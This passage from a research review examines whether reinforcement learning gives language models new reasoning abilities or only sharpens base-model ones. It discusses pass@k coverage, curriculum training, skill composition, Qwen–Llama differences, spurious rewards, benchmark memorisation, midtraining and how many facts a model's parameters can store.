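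After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 and could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. As a problem's success rate p rises, its pass@256 grows with a slope of 256(1 − p)^255. At p = 0 the slope is 256, so a tiny increase in the success rate raises pass@256 by about 256 times as much. At p = 1/8 the slope is about 4 × 10^−13, so more training on a problem that the model already solves in one of eight rollouts can add almost nothing to pass@256. Training still continues on such problems and concentrates probability on answers that were already likely. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on the two larger benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

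They also estimated how many of the changes could be due to chance. If a problem's success rate has not changed, a single success across two equal batches of attempts is as likely to fall in the later batch as in the earlier one, but five successes would all fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gains at the end of training, 17 involved at least two correct answers and three involved at least five. Of the 152 losses, 32 were problems the base model had solved at least five times. Chance alone should produce changes this large about equally often in both directions, so many of the losses must be real. The evidence for lasting gains in this run is limited to a few problems.

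An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence that RL can widen coverage. They trained a model only on problems for which all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, but their method still lowers the probability of the failed answers, which raises the probability of others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks they examined. However, eight failures do not show that the base model cannot solve a problem. If it has a 90% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, eight rollouts will still all fail about 93% of the time. The improvement may have come largely from making rare solutions more likely.

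Their full method gives most weight to problems with no successes and skips those the model solves in at least half of its rollouts. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest improvement was 10 points on AIME 2025, or three problems. The method's pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's.

Zhou found that the problems a model loses are mainly those its base solved in fewer than 10% of attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving within 256 tries. Zhou largely prevented these losses by keeping the model close to its base on problems the base had failed eight times in a row. The size of the effect is uncertain because the published counts conflict, with 654 lost problems in this group alone but 201 in total. Its direction agrees with the overtraining account, and both suggest that the shrinkage Yue and colleagues observed depends on the training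 schedule, so it is poor evidence for a fixed limit.

### Practice at the edge of the model's ability

If RL gets no signal from problems just beyond a model's ability, a developer can find those problems and help the model learn to solve them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model could barely solve or had narrowly failed to solve. They trained the model on these solutions with SFT, then used GRPO to train it on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They sorted the problems again in the next round because training had changed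 which ones were at the limit of the model's ability.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

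These gains do not refute the strict claim, because the teacher supplied solutions in every round. Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, ordinary RL and the full curriculum, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the choice of problems.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge other models' reasoning. It solved only 15% of MATH500, a standard 500-problem test, with one attempt per problem, whereas Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for an older Qwen base model with no reasoning training. A short token limit or a strict answer format may have lowered the scores, and a model could then appear to gain coverage just by learning to answer within the limit or format. The star puzzle of Prakash and Buvanesh is a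 cleaner test of the strict claim, because their model learned the hard version by practising on easier ones, without a teacher.

### Why small open models are weak evidence about the frontier

The largest language model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, and most have between 1.5 and 14 billion. The RL runs were also short. The longest run Yue and colleagues did themselves was 450 steps on 2,000 problems, and Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps on about 7,500. A developer with far more problems, and more varied ones, would not need to repeat each one 20 times and might lose less coverage. Chen and colleagues say they have not tested whether overtraining persists in larger models or with more diverse problems.

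The choice of problems also limits what these tests can show. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base already solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so few problems remain on which RL could show a new ability. Nearly all the tests ask for a single answer and check it once. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that RL might produce new abilities if the model could act repeatedly in an environment and learn from the results.

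It is hard to predict whether RL would add more or fewer solvable problems with a larger base model. A larger base can solve more problems before RL, which leaves fewer to add, but it also finds a first correct answer to more hard problems, which gives RL more to learn from. In Wu and colleagues' counts, the 14-billion-parameter models gained and lost fewer questions than ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they also had different bases and training recipes.

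Repeating the test on frontier models would require access to both the base model and its RL-trained version, and leading developers rarely release either. It would also be expensive. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 20,000 GPU-hours on models of at most 8 billion parameters, with only 184 problems in the final round.

Outsiders often do not know what text a base model was trained on, even when the model is open. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so a solution that looks new after RL may have been in that data. Researchers can remove this doubt by inventing tasks and controlling all of the base model's training data, as they do when they study whether RL can teach a model to combine simple skills into new ones.

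## Can reinforcement learning build new skills from simpler ones?

A model that seems to gain a new skill from RL may have already seen that skill in the web text used for pretraining, so researchers need to control what it learns from before RL. They can invent a task that no web page contains and teach it to an existing model, or they can train a small model from scratch on text they generated. The first method gives less control, because an existing model keeps general habits from pretraining, but it lets researchers test models that can reason in ordinary language.

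### Composing invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the string's mirror image to its end. Applied in that order, they turn "aab" into "ab" and then into "abba".

Yuan and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the functions one at a time. They gave it a function's code and an input string, had it work out the output, and kept the correct answers. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of these answers, so it had to memorise what each named function did. This is rejection fine-tuning, or SFT on a model's own correct answers.

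In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names, and RL gave it a reward of 1 or 0 for the final string. The training and test problems nested different sets of functions, so the model could not pass by remembering particular pairs. Yuan and colleagues compared RL on two-function problems with RL on single functions and with further rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems.

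| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised more than two. The skill was still far from complete, since a model that applied each function correctly 90% of the time and nested them perfectly would solve about 73% of three-function problems and 66% of four-function ones.

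The pass@k curves also differed from those that Yue and colleagues found. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew. On problems with five functions, a model trained with RL on both one- and two-function problems led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with roughly 1,000. Sharpening alone should make the lead shrink with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw only sharpening partly because they used problems that base models could already solve.

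RL also changed the kinds of errors the model made. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in more than a third. After RL on two-function problems, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

This experiment controls the model's exposure to the functions, but not its earlier exposure to nesting. Llama had almost certainly been trained on computer code with nested function calls, and the first stage then trained it only on single calls. RL may have partly restored a behavior that this narrow training had suppressed.

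Whatever its origin, the habit carried over to another task. In Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning, then trained it with RL on the string problems alone. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%. A model with the same RL but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely.

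The fine-tuned model learned only from its own successes, so its weak result does not show that supervised training in general fails here. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave SFT a better chance by training on correct, program-written step-by-step solutions to problems about data structures, such as inserting items into a list and deleting them. SFT did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where RL held up better.

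### A long plateau and then a jump

Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some two-function problems before RL, so RL had successes to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that the starting model never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the pretraining data.

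In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. No success in 12,800 attempts suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a factory handled correctly. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. When they continued training from that point with the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call the jump "grokking", a term for the way some neural networks memorise their training data and only much later learn to generalise.

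The rarity of rewards may explain part of the plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than one of the 48 puzzles is solved per step on average, so most steps teach the model very little. Each success makes further ones more likely, so learning speeds up. If the run had stopped after 400 steps, the model would have seemed to have reached its limit.

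Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump happen sooner. Replaying earlier successes did this, but the model then took longer to reach its final accuracy. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also worked, but made training less stable.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles shared the right skill with the target puzzle, HAS. After training on some basic puzzle families, models in one group of runs practised matching tapes to a pattern and then mastered HAS. Models in another group made little progress on HAS after practising a task of about the same difficulty, reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the numbers. Prakash and Buvanesh saw the same dependence on a shared skill in their star puzzle.

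Partial credit did not always work either. In a harder family, the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape but can add them only at the end. The model earned slightly more partial credit but never produced a complete solution.

HAS is strong evidence against the strict ceiling claim. The model went from no successes to solving the whole family without being shown a solution, and the tests check that its programs work. It did get more information than pass or fail, so the result also shows how much depends on reward design.

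### Training a model from scratch

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything their models learned. They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems. It creates a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and then turns the network into a story, for example about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the result are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

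They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL on problems with 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20 operations. On problems like those in pretraining, RL on each range raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues described.

The result was different on harder problems. The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 group raised pass@128 on both groups, by as much as 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They advise developers to choose problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and to update the selection as the model improves.

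#### How much pretraining exposure is enough?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL could transfer a skill to an unfamiliar story setting. Pretraining included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. RL then used both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty.

RL failed to transfer the skill to the second setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting. The pretraining examples did not have to be difficult, but the model needed to have seen the setting's basic relations. On the harder problems, many of its correct solutions had a different structure from those in the familiar setting, so it was not simply copying solutions and changing the nouns.

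The 1% threshold may not apply to larger models. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million tokens, while 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 55 billion. The results cannot show whether the threshold depends on the examples' share of the data or on their number.

#### Midtraining and RL at equal compute

Zhang and colleagues then divided a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and RL. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of midtraining tokens:

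T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L.

Here N is the number of RL problems, r is the number of rollouts per problem and L is the length of a rollout in tokens. The factor of 5/3 fits a common estimate of training compute, in which learning from a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter. RL needs about 2 more to generate the token and 2 more to score it with a reference model, for a total of 10. With six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, one RL problem takes as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of midtraining.

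Zhang and colleagues compared midtraining alone, RL alone, and mixtures that gave RL 20%, 50% or 80% of the compute. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of the same difficulty, midtraining alone and the 20% mixture beat the runs that gave RL most or all of the compute, and the 20% mixture had the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving RL a large share of the compute worked better. Midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on these problems.

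The best split therefore depended on whether the model had to become reliable on familiar problems or solve harder ones. The runs may have been only roughly matched in compute. If each of the 1,024 items in an RL batch was a separate problem, the formula gives about 2.1 billion tokens for the RL-only run, compared with 1 billion for the midtraining-only run. Midtraining also had the advantage of using complete worked solutions, whereas RL used only whether the model's answers were right. The pretraining budget was the same in every run, so the comparison does not test whether extra compute would help more in pretraining than in RL.

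Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on the harder problems by another 4 to 5 points. The steps could be checked because the program that generated each problem also provided the correct steps.

### Does the model need practice in combining the parts?

In all three studies, RL extended what a model could do when the model had the necessary simpler skills and got at least some reward for trying to combine them. Researchers disagree more about whether the model must also have seen those skills combined before RL.

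Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. He and colleagues tested three models from different families and found that RL on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of operations, while RL on sequences improved both. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by some of DELTA's creators, gave a similar result in mathematics. RL often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but the models still failed on problems that needed two of them together.

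DELTA contains an exception. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, with separate problems for features such as gravity, a moving container or several objects. The model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none before RL. They think combining skills is easier in code because a program can simply include both pieces, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new plan for using them together.

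RL on problems that require combining skills also improves performance in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

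*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found a stricter requirement. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was taught an unfamiliar form of arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers, then trained with RL on chains of three to five problems. RL helped only if the earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without them, the model could solve each problem individually but made no progress on the chains.

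Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. The difficulty of the RL problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began RL with two functions, which their model could sometimes handle, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three problems. A model that has never joined two problems may almost never complete three, which would leave RL with almost no successes to reinforce. Starting RL with chains of two would test this.

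A lack of successes to reinforce cannot explain every result in Ma and Anand (2026), *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They taught models to write programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids. After SFT on single operations, RL produced no working two-step programs, which a lack of successes could explain. But even after SFT had taught two-step programs, RL did not improve performance on three or four steps, and its advantage on two-step problems disappeared at 256 attempts. So a model that learns to combine skills in one task may not do so in another.

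Ma and Anand also found that two-step programs in the SFT data helped only if no single operation could produce the same result. A horizontal flip followed by a vertical one, for instance, would not qualify because it is equivalent to a half-turn. With 250 suitable examples, the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts rose from zero to about 34%.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related result in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using Yuan and colleagues' string functions. When they left a function out of RL, the model could not use it in compositions after extra practice on that function alone, but it could after practice on compositions that contained it.

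### Is a new combination a new capability?

Yuan and colleagues say reinforcement learning can build new skills from simpler ones. They define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. They compare this process with the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 account of human learning, in which people combine simpler skills into a new one and then practise it until it becomes automatic.

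The number of possible combinations supports their view. Even if each of the 25 functions took only one input, there would be 390,625 ways to nest four of them. A model can know the functions without having learned to evaluate all those nests. Similarly, every step of a formal proof follows a known rule, but knowing the rules is not enough to find the proof.

There is also evidence that RL teaches models more than how to repeat a familiar procedure for longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree that shows which calculations feed into which. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and produce tree shapes not seen in training, though some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

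The opposing answer is that RL only makes better use of what earlier training supplied. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with two methods for solving their arithmetic problems, one working forward from the start and the other backward from the result. Each suits a different kind of problem. A model that had learned both methods in SFT reached at least 95% accuracy after RL, because it learned when to use each. Models that had learned only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%. RL never produced the missing method in these models, although using it would have increased their reward. These were short runs on a small model, so they don't rule out that longer training could produce it.

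The bouncing-object experiment supports the same conclusion. After RL, the model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that an object would repeat the same path forever.

Even the HAS puzzles can be interpreted both ways. In one example that Sun and colleagues published, the untrained model already planned to use a finite-state machine, a standard pattern-finding tool that tracks how much of the pattern it has matched. But its factory rejected the tape at the first wrong colour. The trained model's factory went back to an earlier state and continued searching for the pattern. This could be called the correction of a familiar method, but the model had never produced a working factory before.

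The newest evidence makes it harder to separate what RL adds from what pretraining supplies. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. During RL, the model learned to merge several replacements into one valid step and to reuse such steps on other problems. It solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning also improved the model at first, but the gains levelled off and the model produced many invalid shortcuts. The merged steps appeared only when pretraining had organised the simple replacements into procedures that RL could compress.

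Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B when it simplified logic circuits. After RL, the model found short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts beforehand. The starting model already used the individual operations, but it did not regularly merge steps.

The strict ceiling claim is about which problems a model can solve, so it matters little whether a combination of existing skills counts as "new". If combining skills takes a model from almost never solving a problem to solving it regularly, that counts against the claim, even if the model learned every one of those skills in earlier training. The same experiments give more support to the practical ceiling claim, because they show that RL can fail to make progress when the model lacks the simpler skills. Developers can teach some of those skills through midtraining or SFT, so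 a weak result after RL doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed more pretraining.

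## Why does the same reinforcement learning work on one base model and fail on another?

Much of the open research on RL for reasoning uses Qwen base models. When researchers apply the same recipes to Llama models, the gains are often far smaller. If the RL is identical, the difference must come from the base model, so these comparisons directly test the practical ceiling claim. Researchers can also change one thing about the weaker base model and see whether the gap closes.

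### Four reasoning habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, two base models with about 3 billion parameters each. They trained both with the same 250 steps of RL on Countdown, the number game that Yuan and colleagues also used. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

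Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that RL could reinforce. They had another language model look for four of them:

- checking a result (verification)
- abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking)
- setting intermediate goals
- working backward from the target

Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often even than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

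To test whether the habits caused the gap, they fine-tuned Llama before RL on a small set of Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show those habits. After the same RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions reached wrong answers. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. Llama had therefore lacked a way to search for solutions, and it could learn one even from failed searches.

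Those examples came from a stronger model and covered only one game. Gandhi and colleagues then selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on just 8.3 million tokens of this text, followed by RL on Countdown, Llama matched Qwen. A control set of the same size, which the same model rewrote from pages without the habits, helped little, so the rewriting alone can't explain the result. Countdown consists largely of trying combinations and checking them, so these habits may matter less in other tasks.

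If the base model reasons poorly, RL can also reinforce the wrong steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that RL can get stuck if the base picks the correct step too rarely. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and a flawed shortcut gives the right answer 5% of the time. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.2, a correct first step leads to the right answer only 4% of the time, because the other two steps must also be right (0.2 × 0.2). RL therefore favours the shortcut. If the probability is 0.5 per step, a correct first step leads to the right answer 25% of the time, so RL favours the correct step.

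### Random rewards that improved Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen could improve even when the rewards were useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and varied only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
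| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama models and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, mostly gained little or got worse with the random and wrong rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to a habit from pretraining. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code, which it could not run, and predicted the output. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. RL with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. With correct rewards, the share rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's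 score by almost 22 points.

Random rewards don't favour any particular habit, so something else had to push the model toward code. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Under random rewards, clipping tends to push a token's probability back up if it has fallen past the lower limit, and back down if it has risen past the upper one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% in each direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would then have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. This makes answers that were already likely even more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and separate runs improved or got worse by chance.

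### Had Qwen seen the test?

A simpler explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that Qwen had memorized those likely answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, neither model completed any question this way. Qwen had evidently seen many MATH500 problems in pretraining, and random rewards may have helped it recall the answers.

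Qwen improved steadily when trained with correct rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, where the reward depended on how close each answer came. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. But even on these problems, Qwen improved more than Llama. With correct rewards, Qwen's average reward rose above the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's did not. Memorised test questions can therefore explain much of the random-reward effect on MATH500, but not all of Qwen's advantage.

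Low starting scores also made the gains look larger. Qwen's base models did much worse when researchers put questions in the standard chat format, and much of the apparent improvement from RL came from adapting to that format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH500 score by about 19 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several RL papers with official or standardised results, argue that RL should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

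Later studies disagree about the cause. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce. Shao and colleagues still explained the gains by clipping in a 2026 revision of their paper, and added that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

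A large gain on Qwen may reveal little about RL, which matters for the ceiling debate because many of the experiments on sharpening and coverage used Qwen base models and public math tests. Yue and colleagues' experiments were among them, although their Llama and coding results do not depend on Qwen's memorization of MATH500.

### One model at different stages of training

Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which part of their earlier training matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead compared versions of a single model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that its developers had saved during pretraining and midtraining. They gave each version 500 steps of the same RL on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

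After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, RL with correct rewards raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. At the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, the same RL raised accuracy by 79.5 points, even though the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before RL. More pretraining had greatly increased the gain from RL, but the starting score barely reflected this. Two other versions both started at 3.5%, yet their best RL runs ended at 8.5% and 55%.

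Random rewards began to help only in midtraining. Five billion tokens into that stage, they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, with most of the gain coming from four of them. The effect was erratic across twelve midtraining versions, ranging from an average loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether a better base learns more only because it writes better rollouts. They trained the version from the end of pretraining and the early midtraining version on the same stored rollouts, with the same random rewards. When both trained on the midtrained version's rollouts, the midtrained version gained 13.7 points on average and the pretrained version gained 2.9. When both trained on the pretrained version's rollouts, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. So a base affects RL through how it responds to an update as well as through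 what it samples. The experiments don't show whether RL expanded coverage, because they did not measure pass@k.

### Midtraining that made Llama respond

*OctoThinker* tried to make Llama respond to RL as Qwen does. It began with another direct comparison of the two 3-billion-parameter base models, this time training both with GRPO on competition mathematics. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and better. Llama often wrote an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

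OctoThinker gave Llama 20 billion tokens of midtraining on different data and then repeated the RL. Midtraining on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web text, led to large gains after RL, while using another such collection, FineMath-4plus, led to marginal gains and left the repetition in place. The two resulting models had differed only slightly before RL.

Making long worked solutions 10% of the data raised the results further but also made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in response length. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, made training more stable. More midtraining also helped. Models midtrained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token model scored higher after it.

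For the final recipe, the team trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on another 20 billion. In the most successful 3-billion-parameter version, long worked solutions made up 30% of those 20 billion. This training raised the model's MATH500 score from 7% to 26% before RL. After RL, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics.

The long solutions came from stronger reasoning models, so part of the improvement is distillation. OctoThinker lists a recipe without it as future work.

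### Repeats on other and newer bases

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on seven base models from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Midtraining on about 27 billion tokens, followed by RL, raised the average score on six mathematics, coding and science tests from under 12 to between 29 and 42. RL alone achieved much less on most of the models and left their AIME scores near zero.

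Much of that improvement came before RL. Midtraining on mostly mathematical data raised one 8-billion-parameter Granite model's average score in mathematics from 9% to 36%. Midtraining also affected how much RL later helped. When the midtraining data included science, RL raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, by 17 to 28 points. Changing the mix of problems used in RL moved the overall average by less than two points. RL altered about 5% of a model's parameters whether or not midtraining had come first, but it improved midtrained models far more.

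Newer base models often already include this preparation. Olmo 3's midtraining data contained written-out reasoning, and Ettinger and colleagues successfully applied RL to its 7-billion-parameter base without SFT. Extra midtraining can hurt a base that is already well prepared. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), ordinary next-token midtraining lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base.

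A model may also score higher after RL only because it started higher. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that a midtrained model kept a lead of about two points on a software-engineering test through 20 steps of RL, but the run was too short to show whether RL would widen the lead. A base model can also improve on its training problems without improving on new ones. This happened with an OLMo model in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), whereas Llama and Qwen improved on new problems under the same simple set-up.

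### Where the limit lies

These comparisons partly support the practical ceiling claim, because the base model had a very large effect on the result when the RL was held fixed. But the limit depends on the state of the base model when RL begins, and pretraining is only one way to change that state. OctoThinker's intervention left Llama's original pretraining unchanged, yet it raised Llama's result after RL from well below Qwen's to about equal.

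The extra training was small compared with pretraining. PRISM used 27 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 5.5 trillion used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model, and OctoThinker used 220 billion, or 4% of that total. Just 8.3 million tokens were enough to prepare Llama for Countdown, but only for that one game.

It is less clear how far midtraining can raise the limit. The Llama models had already been through full pretraining, and none of these studies tested midtraining on a base model as undertrained as the earliest OLMo 2 version. Midtraining may work mainly by making knowledge from pretraining easier to use, in which case a base model without that knowledge would need much more midtraining. The most successful recipes also used solutions from stronger models, which a developer at the frontier does not have.

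## Does pretraining fix what a model knows, what it can do, or both?

A common view, as Raschka puts it, is that pretraining gives the model knowledge, and SFT and RL let the model use it. Separating facts from procedures helps test this view. A model has to store a fact, such as the year a university opened, because there is no way to work it out, but it can apply a procedure, such as a way of solving equations, to problems it has never seen.

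### How many facts fit in a network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store in bits. A year that is equally likely to be any of 512 takes nine bits, because nine yes-or-no answers identify it. Using controlled sets of facts, they found that models can store about two bits per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimated to be more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

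RL does not add parameters, so it cannot raise this limit. Real models store fewer facts than the limit suggests, because many facts appear only a few times in their training data and because language and reasoning also take up parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how recall depends on model size, using 1,400 questions that ranged from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total parameter count predicted the score better than the number used per token, which suggests that facts are spread over the whole network.

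Newer models scored hardly better on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. The score rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months, according to an estimate known as the densing law. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, the score would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

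The link with size comes partly from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The flat trend over time is harder to explain this way. The largest reference models were also among the newest, so the selection should, if anything, have favoured newer models.

### Why rewards are a poor way to teach facts

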